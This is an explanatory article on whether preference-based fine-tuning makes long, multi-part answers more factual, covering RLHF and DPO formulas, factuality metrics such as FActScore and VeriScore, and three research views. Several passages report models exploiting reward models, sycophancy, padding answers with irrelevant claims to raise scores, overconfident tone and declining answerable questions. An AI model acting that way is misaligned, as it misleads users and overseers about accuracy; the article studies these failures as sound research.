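# Does preference-based fine-tuning make answers to complex questions more factual?

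## What preference-based fine-tuning is and what it means for an answer to be grounded

Preference-based fine-tuning trains a language model on comparisons between answers. A person or a program marks which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and training then makes the model more likely to write answers like that one. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people make the comparisons. OpenAI credited RLHF with much of the success of the first ChatGPT, and since late 2023 developers have treated some version of preference tuning as a basic requirement for releasing a good assistant.

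Preference-based fine-tuning suits goals that nobody can write down as a rule. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Neither poem is the correct one, so a reader can only say which he prefers. By contrast, the question of who is president of the United States has one right answer, whatever anybody prefers. Much of what people ask an assistant falls between the two. A biography or an explanation of a disease leaves room for taste in tone and arrangement, but it also contains dozens of statements that are either true or false, and it is not obvious that training on preferences makes those statements more accurate.

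### From raw text to a tuned model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text, most of it from the web. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. When Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it continued with George W. Bush and then moved on to the governor of Florida, gambling legislation and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which went through RLHF and other later training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. In this example, the central fact was available before any tuning, and the delivery changed most.

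The next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, which became the template for the field. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labelers and used some 13,000 prompts for this step.

Ouyang and colleagues then had labelers rank between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs of answers. Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the training data contains a good deal of disagreement.

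People cannot score every answer a model writes during training, so Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which answer the labelers would choose. The reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model being trained answers another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights of the model being trained to make high-scoring answers more probable. If this process is pushed too hard, the model learns to write answers that the reward model overrates, so the designers subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from the SFT model it started from.

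Training recipes have since become longer. Tülu 3, from 2024, used about a million examples for supervised fine-tuning, about a million preference pairs, and then a short run of reinforcement learning on roughly 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can verify. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert describes preference tuning as one of several stages and says it mainly affects style, with a smaller effect on capabilities. So when a new assistant is more accurate than the last, the gain may come from a stage that didn't use preferences.

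### The formulas

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, its reward, and that the gap between two rewards fixes how often people prefer one answer to the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $P$ is a probability, $\succ$ means "preferred to", the vertical bar means "given", and $e$ is the base of natural logarithms. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

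Suppose the first answer has a reward of 1.2 and the second a reward of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, so the model implies a 69% chance that the first answer is preferred. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 imply the same 69%, because only the gap matters. A reward therefore rates an answer only relative to other answers, and one answer can be preferred even when both are full of errors.

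Developers fit a reward model $r_\phi$, with adjustable weights $\phi$, by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$ over all the pairs, where $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. In the example, this loss is 0.37 if the labeler chose the first answer and 1.17 if she chose the second.

The reinforcement learning step then pursues the following objective, in the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*:

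$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The language model being trained is $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts $x$ from a collection $\mathcal{D}$ and over the model's answers to them. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model that training starts from, normally the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this difference.

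The exact solution to this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. In the running example, with $\beta$ at 1, the odds of the first answer over the second rise by a factor of about 2.2. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the factor is nearly 3,000. A small $\beta$ can therefore make the model almost always produce the first answer rather than the second, even though three labelers in ten would not share that preference.

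Rafailov and colleagues ran the same solution backwards. It expresses the reward through the probabilities of the two language models, as $\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting the reward of one answer from that of the other cancels the prompt term, and the Bradley-Terry formula then needs no separate reward model at all. With $s(x,y)$ for the part of the reward that does not cancel, what remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

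$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad s(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, the quantity that training reduces. $\mathcal{D}$ now stands for a fixed set of prompts with their winning and losing answers, and the other symbols keep their meaning. The loss shrinks as the tuned model favors the winner over the loser by a wider margin than its reference does. Lambert points out that the probabilities of both answers often fall during DPO, with the loser's falling further. Some of the model's probability then moves to text outside the comparison data, and researchers do not understand the consequences well.

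PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization) are online methods, meaning the current model keeps writing new answers during training and learns from their scores. InstructGPT used PPO. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) proposed GRPO as an alternative that needs fewer computing resources and judges each answer against the average of a group. DPO in its basic form learns from a fixed set of answer pairs that the starting model or other models wrote earlier, so it never scores mistakes that first appear during training.

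No term in these formulas measures whether an answer is true. The reward represents what the judge prefers, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ represents what the model would have written without this training, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the model is penalized for departing from that. The penalty discourages changes to the SFT model's correct and incorrect answers alike. Accuracy therefore affects training only through whoever or whatever chooses the preferred answer. If labelers prefer a confident false answer to a hesitant true one, training works as designed and makes the false answer more probable.

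Who or what chooses the preferred answer varies a great deal. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first when they gathered training data, and told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, observe that the popular open preference datasets are general-purpose collections, usually from crowd workers, with no explicit attention to trustworthiness. The chooser is now often another language model. According to Lambert, the preference data for two open models of 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, paired preferred answers from a model with 32 billion parameters with rejected answers from a model of the same family with 0.6 billion, so authorship alone determined the winner. All of these are general preferences, which compare overall quality with no separate check of facts. In factuality preferences,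 the answer that scores better on a fact check wins. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used factuality preferences with the DPO loss given above, changing only how the preferred answer was chosen.

### Factuality, faithfulness and coherence

An answer is grounded when evidence supports its claims, whether that evidence is general knowledge or a document the user has supplied. Researchers call an answer factual if its claims agree with established knowledge about the world, and faithful if they agree with the supplied documents. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) adopted this distinction but noted that some researchers treat the source text itself as the "fact", which makes the two terms interchangeable.

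A hallucination is a claim that the model states as fact but the relevant evidence does not support. Some hallucinations are plain errors. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of the claim that Thomas Edison developed the first practical telephone. Others sound factual, but no one can find evidence for them, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) counts those as factuality failures too.

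Coherence concerns the answer's own parts: whether they fit together, follow in a sensible order and support the conclusion.

An answer to a single question can fail in any of these ways. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a hypothetical article reporting that the FDA, the American drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. If the article also said that the West African Ebola epidemic ended in 2016, and a user asked whether the approval came in time for it, a sound answer would give both years and conclude that the approval came about three years too late.

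Now suppose the article misprints the year of approval as 2018. An answer that repeats the error is faithful to the article but factually wrong. Correcting the year to 2019 would make the answer true but unfaithful, which matters to a user who wanted to know what the article said. In an example from *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark for summaries, the passage states that water has a smell, so the sentence "water is odorless" is a hallucination even though it is true.

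Even with the correct article restored, an answer can be incoherent if it gives both years correctly but concludes that the approval came in time, which the dates contradict. A subtler failure is to conclude, correctly, that the approval came too late, "because the FDA is an American agency". Each fact in that answer is true, but the agency's nationality doesn't explain why the approval was too late.

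The boundaries between these categories are not settled. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* classifies a conflict with the answer's own earlier text under faithfulness, and the 2025 taxonomy takes the many overlapping schemes as a sign that researchers are still working out the categories. Keeping coherence separate is still useful in practice, because evaluators commonly score a long answer by splitting it into short claims and checking them one at a time. That method could pass both facts in the FDA answer even though one is irrelevant to the other.

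### What makes a question complex

A question is complex when it needs a long answer, has several parts, or requires combining several facts. Many real questions are complex in more than one of these ways. "What is the capital of France?" is a simple question because its answer makes a single claim, which takes one lookup to check.

A biography may contain twenty or thirty claims, some true and some false, so its accuracy is better described by the proportion that are true than by a single verdict of right or wrong. Checking it also takes more work. Tian and colleagues cite an earlier finding that professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes to check one machine-written biography of a well-known person, and that annotating 505 of them cost about $2,000. Answers with more claims are also less likely to be free of errors. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an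 answer with twenty claims has only a 36% chance of containing no errors. The preference label covers the whole answer, so if one claim in twenty is false, the label doesn't identify which one.

An answer to a question with several parts can be accurate but incomplete. For example, an answer to "What are the symptoms of a stroke, who is most at risk, and what should a bystander do first?" can correctly describe the symptoms and risk groups but leave out what a bystander should do. The checker therefore has to read the question as closely as the answer, and may need a different source for each part. Comparing answers makes this harder, because a judge must choose even when one answer is complete but contains an error and the other is accurate but leaves something out, and the label doesn't include the reason for the choice.

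A multi-hop question requires combining two or more separate facts. The Ebola question is a small example, since neither date settles it alone. A checker has to verify both the facts and the reasoning that leads from them to the conclusion, because a correct conclusion is poor evidence that either is right. An answer that put the approval in 2021 and the end of the epidemic in 2014 would still correctly report that the vaccine came too late, and a blind guess between "in time" and "too late" would be right half the time. Lambert describes the same gap in outcome reward models, which learn to predict whether a solution ends in the correct answer, so their training signal doesn't capture reasoning errors along the way. Process reward models can capture those errors because they score each step separately, but someone has to label every step to train them.

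## How factual grounding is measured in long and multi-part answers

Researchers usually measure the grounding of a long answer in three steps. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims, each a short statement of one fact. A search tool then retrieves evidence about each claim from Wikipedia or the web. Finally, a language model checks whether the evidence supports each claim. The share of claims that are supported is the answer's factual precision.

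Researchers studying preference tuning use these scores to measure whether a tuned model has become more accurate and, when building factuality preferences, to pick the preferred answer. A mistake in the checker can therefore distort both the training and the reported result.

### From an answer to a set of verdicts

Checkers split answers into individual facts because one sentence often contains both true and false statements. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that ChatGPT's sentences contained an average of 4.4 facts, and that about 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones.

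How finely the program splits a sentence affects the score. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) treats "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." as a single claim. A finer splitter would produce three claims, covering the founder, the year and the place. If an answer gives the year as 1995, the finer splitter finds two of the three claims supported, a precision of 67%. *VERISCORE* counts a claim as unsupported if any part is wrong, so the same sentence scores zero.

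Each claim must also make sense alone. A checker can't verify "His notable film credits include The Game" without knowing who "he" is, so Song and colleagues show the splitter up to three sentences before the one being split and one sentence after. Current splitters rarely misreport an answer. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors read 410 extracted claims and found one that misstated the answer and 13 that needed more context. *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that when a splitter does alter a claim, the checker judges a statement the answer never made. Splitting is also less repeatable than these low error rates suggest. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers twice and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

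VeriScore, the tool that Song and colleagues built, uses each claim as a Google query and checks it only against the titles and short text snippets of up to ten results. It then marks the claim as supported or unsupported, and "unsupported" covers both claims that the results contradict and claims that they don't settle. When people labeled 320 claims against such results, they found 55% supported, fewer than 3% contradicted and the other 42% unsettled. Most unsupported claims are therefore unsettled and may still be true. For example, the claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era was unsupported because no search result mentioned stuffed tigers and the Meiji era together.

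### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Min and colleagues designed FActScore for biographies, which consist mostly of specific, checkable statements. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages and paid annotators to check every claim against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which searches the web before answering, 71.5%. Because human checking is expensive, Min and colleagues also built the automatic version that most later studies use.

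FActScore assumes that every claim is checkable, that all claims matter equally and that the source doesn't contradict itself. These assumptions hold better for simple facts, such as birth dates, than for explanations. Google DeepMind's Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), from 2024, was an attempt to go beyond biographies. It came with LongFact, a set of prompts on 38 topics written by GPT-4. Each prompt calls for several paragraphs about an object or a concept. SAFE rewrites vague claims so that they stand alone, discards those it classifies as irrelevant and checks the rest with Google Search.

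VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims about events or states, leaving out advice, opinion and fiction. Song and colleagues found that it extracted about two claims per sentence from GPT-4's biographies and, as intended, far fewer from its short stories, at 0.03 per sentence.

| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Wikipedia | Google Search | Google Search, up to ten results per claim |
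| Uncheckable statements | Scored like any other claim | Extracted, then put through a relevance filter | Left out from the start |
| Score | Precision | F1@K | F1@K |
| Agreement with people | Average score within 2 points of the human score, with the best settings | Same verdict as crowd workers on 72% of claims | Same verdict as a two-person consensus on 84% of claims |
| Known errors | Leaves pronouns unexplained; accepts some unsupported claims | Filter also discards checkable claims; claims overlap | Rejects many true claims; counts repeated claims separately |

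The agreement figures measure different things. FActScore's figure describes an average over many biographies, in which wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT judged individual claims more accurately than a small Llama model but tended to accept unsupported ones, which inflated its averages. The Llama model made more mistakes, but when combined with a second check, its averages came closer to the human score because the mistakes were balanced. Balanced mistakes do little harm when ranking models but more in preference tuning, where the score has to pick the better of two answers and averages over far fewer verdicts.

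SAFE's developers found that it agreed with crowd workers on 72% of about 16,000 claims. They also examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76, so crowd workers' errors explain some of the disagreement. Song and colleagues had three raters compare SAFE's lists of claims with VeriScore's, and the raters preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments. However, Song and colleagues ran SAFE without its relevance filter to save time and money. The result shows that VeriScore is better at splitting answers into claims, but it isn't a fair test of SAFE as a whole.

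Amatya and colleagues recently ran the most informative check of VeriScore. Two of them independently labeled 300 claims and agreed on 78%, so the 84% in the table is about as much as anyone could expect. Where the two annotators agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Its precision scores are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

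### Precision, recall and F1@K

Precision alone favors answers that say little. Min and colleagues give the example of a short, high-precision biography of Mary I of England that tells how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she became queen. Recall is meant to measure such omissions, but measuring it properly requires a list of every fact a good answer should contain, and no such list exists for most open questions.

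SAFE's developers replaced the list with a number, $K$, which stands for how many supported claims are enough. If an answer makes $T$ claims and evidence supports $S$ of them, then

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

Here $P$ is precision and $R_K$ is recall, which stops rising once the answer has $K$ supported claims. $F_1@K$ is the harmonic mean of $P$ and $R_K$, an average that stays low if either number is low. $F_1@K$ is zero when $S$ is zero.

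Take two answers to the same question, with $K$ set at 20:

| | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Precision | Recall | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 20 | 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Short answer | 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The short answer scores higher on precision, but the long one scores higher on F1@20 despite its five unsupported claims. Preference pairs built on either metric would train a model to write the kind of answer that scores higher on it. Which answer is better depends on the user, and someone checking a drug dose would probably want the short one.

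The ranking also depends on $K$. If $K$ were 6 or less, the short answer would also score higher on F1@K. Song and colleagues set $K$ separately for each kind of question, at the median number of claims per answer across all the models they compared, which was 32 for LongFact and 11 for a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. Adding a model to the comparison can therefore change every other model's score. Amatya and colleagues calculated F1@K for one set of biographies by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and got 0.44 with $K$ at 5 and 0.33 with $K$ at 29. In another comparison, a model's statistically significant gain disappeared when $K$ rose from 20 to 23.

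F1@K has a more basic weakness on questions with several parts, because it counts claims regardless of what they are about. For the earlier question about the symptoms of a stroke, who is at risk and what a bystander should do, an answer with twenty true claims about symptoms and nothing else gets a perfect F1@20. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) come closer to a proper measure of recall in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*. They sample eight answers to each question from a model, check the claims against Wikipedia and keep the important supported ones as a checklist. Recall is then the share of the checklist that a new answer gets right. This can reveal a missing part only if at least one of the eight sampled answers covered it.

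### How much the scores move when the model stays the same

Changing the source used to check answers can change a factuality score more than training does. Amatya and colleagues checked biographies first against web search and then against each person's Wikipedia article. Precision fell by about twenty points for every model that wrote at length, and the ranking of the models changed. The Wikipedia passages supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported. A true fact missing from the article counts against the model just as an invented one does.

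The choice of questions matters at least as much. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the same checker to test MiMo-7B, a small model from Xiaomi, on two sets of prompts. Evidence supported 85% of its claims on LongFact and 19% on FActScore's biographies. The obscurity of the subjects probably explains part of the difference. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

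Scores from different papers may not be comparable even when they come from the same tool. Song and colleagues trained small open models to run VeriScore cheaply, whereas *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs it with GPT-5. Amatya and colleagues measured a precision of 36% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on biographies, before any further training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, reported 26% for the same model on the same task, also with VeriScore. On Alpaca-Fact, a set of everyday requests for information, the two teams nearly agreed on precision, at 62% and 60%, but counted 20 and 31 supported claims per answer. The teams may have generated the answers differently, but whatever the reason, a score from one paper is a poor baseline for another. A gain is most informative when the same team has scored the model before and after training with the same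 checker.

Newer test sets cover a wider range of questions. Chen and colleagues used six, including FactBench, which draws on real user requests, and FACTORY, a 2025 set whose prompts people have verified. Checking the answers remains difficult. *TriQua* (2026) notes that few collections of long answers outside biographies include human verdicts on each claim, because such verdicts are expensive, so there is little data for testing a checker. Research reports written by AI agents are even harder to check. *DeepFact* (2026) presents a checker for these reports that searches the wider literature. The paper reports that the checker can still miss decisive evidence, misread a close match or overlook a specialized claim inside a long sentence.

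### TruthfulQA, FACTS Grounding and the multi-hop tests

Many studies of preference tuning report results on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that can lead a model to repeat popular misconceptions. One question is what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. Many people would say arthritis, but the reference answer is that nothing in particular happens.

In the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, the researcher supplies the possible answers and checks which one the model assigns the highest probability. The model writes nothing, so it cannot invent a date or an award. In long answers, Min and colleagues found more errors when the subject was an obscure person and in the later parts of the answer. TruthfulQA tests well-known myths one at a time, so a model could learn to reject all 817 and still make up half of a biography.

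TruthfulQA is more realistic when models answer in their own words, but those answers are harder to grade reliably. Amatya and colleagues graded free-form answers to all the questions with GPT-4o and then with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and up to a third of the grades changed. In the same study, one fine-tuned model lost about 18 points on TruthfulQA while its precision on biographies stayed within a point of the original model's. A gain or loss on TruthfulQA is therefore weak evidence that a model's long answers have become more or less factual.

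FACTS Grounding tests whether a model can answer a request using only the long document supplied with it. Under the official rules, language models acting as judges first disqualify answers that don't address the request, then pass each remaining answer only if the document supports every claim in it.

That strictness makes a large difference. Wang and colleagues ran the public questions with their own judge and found that the documents supported 85.2% of MiMo-7B's claims but fully supported only 35.0% of its answers. With an average of about 14 claims per answer, randomly distributed errors would leave only about one answer in ten error-free, so the errors probably cluster in some answers, or shorter answers raise the figure. The 35% matters more to a user who needs to rely on a whole summary. Wang and colleagues counted refusals as correct, so their figures aren't comparable with official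 ones.

HotpotQA and MuSiQue are benchmarks of multi-hop questions. HotpotQA, from 2018, has questions that require combining facts from two Wikipedia articles. MuSiQue, from 2022, chains together two to four simpler questions and makes it harder to guess the answer from only one of them. Both compare a model's answer with a short reference answer, such as a name or a year, and score it by exact match or by shared words. The shared-word score, also called F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's words that appear in the reference and the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer. This F1 has no $K$ and does not measure whether claims are true.

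If the reference answer is "Marie Curie", the answer "Curie" scores 0.67, and "Pierre Curie", which names the wrong person, scores 0.50. A correct thirty-word explanation that includes her full name scores only about 0.13, because most of its words aren't in the reference. Researchers who want to test longer answers therefore have to extract the final answer first or ask a language model to grade the response.

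Both tests can also score whether the model picks out the right supporting sentences (in HotpotQA) or paragraphs (in MuSiQue). This gives some protection against lucky guesses, but it doesn't check the reasoning that connects the facts.

### What claim-by-claim checking misses

Checking each claim separately can miss a false answer, even when every check is correct. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked Llama-2-13b-chat for a biography of Dick Hanley, a name shared by a swimmer and an American football figure. The model gave the swimmer's year of birth, 1936, and the football figure's year of death, 1970. Wikipedia supports each claim about one Dick Hanley or the other, so the biography gets a FActScore of 100% even though the person it describes never existed.

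Chiang and Lee collected 500 names shared by more than one person and gave models Wikipedia passages that could describe several people. They then changed FActScore's scoring so that all the claims a reader would take to be about one person had to match one person's page. When human annotators applied both methods, the change lowered Llama-2-13b-chat's score from 94.8% to 78.4% and that of Tulu-v2-13b-dpo, a model tuned with DPO, from 91.9% to 83.2%, which reversed their ranking. Shared names are rarer in ordinary use than in this test, but the result shows that FActScore can give the less accurate of two models the higher score.

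Order can mislead in the same way. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of a story in which Mike is violent toward Amy, who leaves him and later goes out with John. Putting the outing first makes it look like the cause of the violence, although every event in the retelling took place. Zheng and colleagues built the MontageLie benchmark from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. A language model split each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model then wrote them up in the new order as a smooth story.

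Zheng and colleagues measured how often a checker scored the correct summary above a shuffled one, where guessing would give 50%. FActScore did so 50.5% of the time. The best result, 64.2%, came from GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, reading the whole text at once. Current models may do much better. A stronger model wouldn't help FActScore, because a judge that sees one claim at a time can't see the order. Zheng and colleagues also proposed DoveScore, which checks the sequence of events as well as the individual facts, and it beat the existing claim-by-claim methods by more than 8%.

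False links between true facts, like the one in the FDA answer, are harder to catch. Chiang and Lee imagine a sentence saying that Tokyo has about 14 million inhabitants because no Japanese mountain is higher than Mount Fuji. Splitting the sentence into separate claims removes the "because", which is its only error. They left this kind of error to future work.

Splitting an answer into small claims can let bad reasoning pass, because the links between the claims go unchecked. Song and colleagues discuss an answer stating that Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as a martial artist. Confirming the victory and the reputation separately doesn't confirm that one strengthened the other. Checking the whole statement together requires a search result that makes the same connection, and often there isn't one, so good reasoning can fail the check. This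 matters most for multi-step questions, where the links are a large part of the answer.

Claims that are true but irrelevant can also inflate factuality scores. Min and colleagues had annotators mark claims irrelevant to the prompt and gave those claims no credit, but automatic checkers often omit this step. When Amatya and colleagues added a relevance filter to VeriScore, the measured precision of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct dropped from 35% to 28% on biographies and from 62% to 49% on Alpaca-Fact. The true drop is probably smaller, because the filter also removed many relevant claims. Models trained on unfiltered scores can learn to raise them by adding irrelevant claims.

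Evaluations seldom score coherence separately. Min and colleagues explicitly exclude it from FActScore, and VeriScore doesn't measure it either. Li, Wang and colleagues count it as part of overall quality, along with readability and following instructions, and have a language model judge which of two answers is better. A higher win rate could therefore come from a better argument or just from a friendlier tone.

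Asking people whether a text reads well isn't enough to test its coherence either. Annotators checked 200 shuffled stories from MontageLie and found that 94% to 98% read smoothly, depending on the degree of shuffling. A useful test would need to check whether the stated facts support the conclusion, and DoveScore does this only where that support depends on the order of events.

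## Three views of what preference tuning does to factual accuracy

Researchers disagree about whether preference tuning makes answers more accurate. Some think it helps, because a pretrained model contains more knowledge than its answers show, and scoring those answers can train it to answer when it has the information and respond "I don't know" when it doesn't. Others think it trains models to produce answers that win approval, which depends on confidence, length and agreement as well as truth. A third group thinks the method itself is neutral and the result depends on who or what picks the preferred answer, and on what evidence. Few people hold any of these views without reservations. John Schulman, for example, made the best-known argument that preference tuning helps, but also raised some of the best objections to it.

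### Training a model to say what it knows

Schulman co-founded OpenAI and was leading a team there on ChatGPT and RLHF when he gave his talk at UC Berkeley in 2023. According to The Decoder, he compared what a model learns in pretraining to a network of facts. Fine-tuning on a small set of examples mostly teaches the model to use that network. If an example asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and gives the answer "sci-fi", a model that already has this fact learns to answer questions correctly.

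Now suppose an example asks for the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the model never came across *Solo* in pretraining. The answer in the example is correct, but the model has no basis for it. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated the argument step by step and noted that the model might memorize only this one answer, which does little harm. But developers want a model to generalize from its examples, and a model that generalizes from this one learns to make things up. Imitation can also cause the opposite problem, because an example that declines to answer teaches a model to withhold the answer if it happens to know it.

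The people who write the examples can't avoid these mistakes, because they don't know which facts the model has learned. Having a stronger model write the examples doesn't solve the problem. A small model that imitates ChatGPT learns to state facts that ChatGPT had learned but the small model hasn't, so Schulman predicted that it would hallucinate more.

Schulman's argument also assumes that a model can estimate whether it knows the answer, which he said models seem able to do, at least for simple questions. Imitation can teach a model to express doubt, challenge a false premise or admit a mistake, but it can't teach the model when to do so. Reinforcement learning can teach this because the model produces its own answers and receives a score for each. Goldberg adds that some imitation has to come first, since a model that never says "I don't know" can't be rewarded for saying it.

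Goldberg suggests a high score for a correct answer, a fairly low one for abstention and a strongly negative one for a false answer. Suppose these are 10, 2 and −10. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns it $10p - 10(1-p)$ points on average, which is more than 2 only if $p$ is above 0.6. A model that can estimate $p$ would therefore learn to answer when it is more than 60% sure and abstain otherwise. Goldberg warns that these scores are hard to get right, and that a model may learn to say "I don't know" too often.

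Ouyang and colleagues gave a simpler reason for expecting InstructGPT to be more truthful. Predicting the next word of a web page is a different goal from helping a user, and users normally want the truth even if they don't ask for it. Labelers who try to work out what the user wanted should therefore mark down invented facts. This argument assumes that labelers can recognize invented facts, but not that the model knows the limits of its own knowledge.

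One of Goldberg's readers doubted that fine-tuning leaves a model's network of facts unchanged. If training adjusts all the weights, the *Solo* example might teach the model the fact as well as the habit of answering. Another reader pointed out that InstructGPT's SFT models had made things up less often than the RLHF versions, the opposite of what one would expect from Schulman's argument.

A larger gap is that the argument explains how imitation can teach a model to guess but only assumes that preference tuning penalizes guessing. Goldberg expects made-up answers to get bad scores in the long run, and the automatic scorer he proposes would compare each answer with one written by a person, which is close to a fact check. But a labeler comparing two answers without a reference may not notice that either is made up. Schulman's objection to imitation also seems to apply to preference tuning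 when the preferred answer comes from a larger model, as in the data for Olmo 3, because that answer may contain facts that the model in training lacks.

Schulman acknowledged much of this. A long answer may contain only one mistake, such as a single error in 100 lines of code. OpenAI's reward model learned from rankings, which don't reliably show how much more correct the better answer was. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a trivial slip can lower an answer's score as much as a dangerous error if every labeler notices both. Labelers also lacked some of the information they needed, so RLHF rewarded "what's convincing, what sounds right". When it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI had similarly acknowledged that its reinforcement learning had no source of truth and that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer.

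### Training a model to win approval

In the abstract of another talk, *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Schulman (2023) described RLHF as a series of approximations and warned that every one of them can take the outcome further from what developers wanted. Those who expect preference tuning to reward approval think the first approximation fails, where a person's judgment is used in place of the truth. *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* takes a middle position. It predicts that optimizing human judgments will probably make models considerably more truthful in the short term, but reports signs that this was already failing with WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web.

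Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, explain why annotators' judgments might not reflect an answer's accuracy. Annotators look for shortcuts, so they are more likely to judge an answer by its fluency, which they can see at a glance, than by details such as dates, which they would have to look up. Hosking and colleagues also suspect that annotators form an early impression of an answer and let it influence their judgment of each type of error. A confident tone improves that impression, and in their experiments annotators missed more factual errors in assertive answers.

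Length and agreement can win approval too. OpenAI said at launch that ChatGPT was often too wordy and attributed this to bias. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found optimizing for preferences can sacrifice truthfulness for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Training would then reinforce whatever wins comparisons, whether or not accuracy also improves.

Hosking and colleagues found that assertive answers got higher ratings, but they couldn't tell which caused which. They also found evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, but call it preliminary because the models they compared differed in other ways. One model earned good ratings with a less assertive tone, so quality and assertiveness don't have to rise together.

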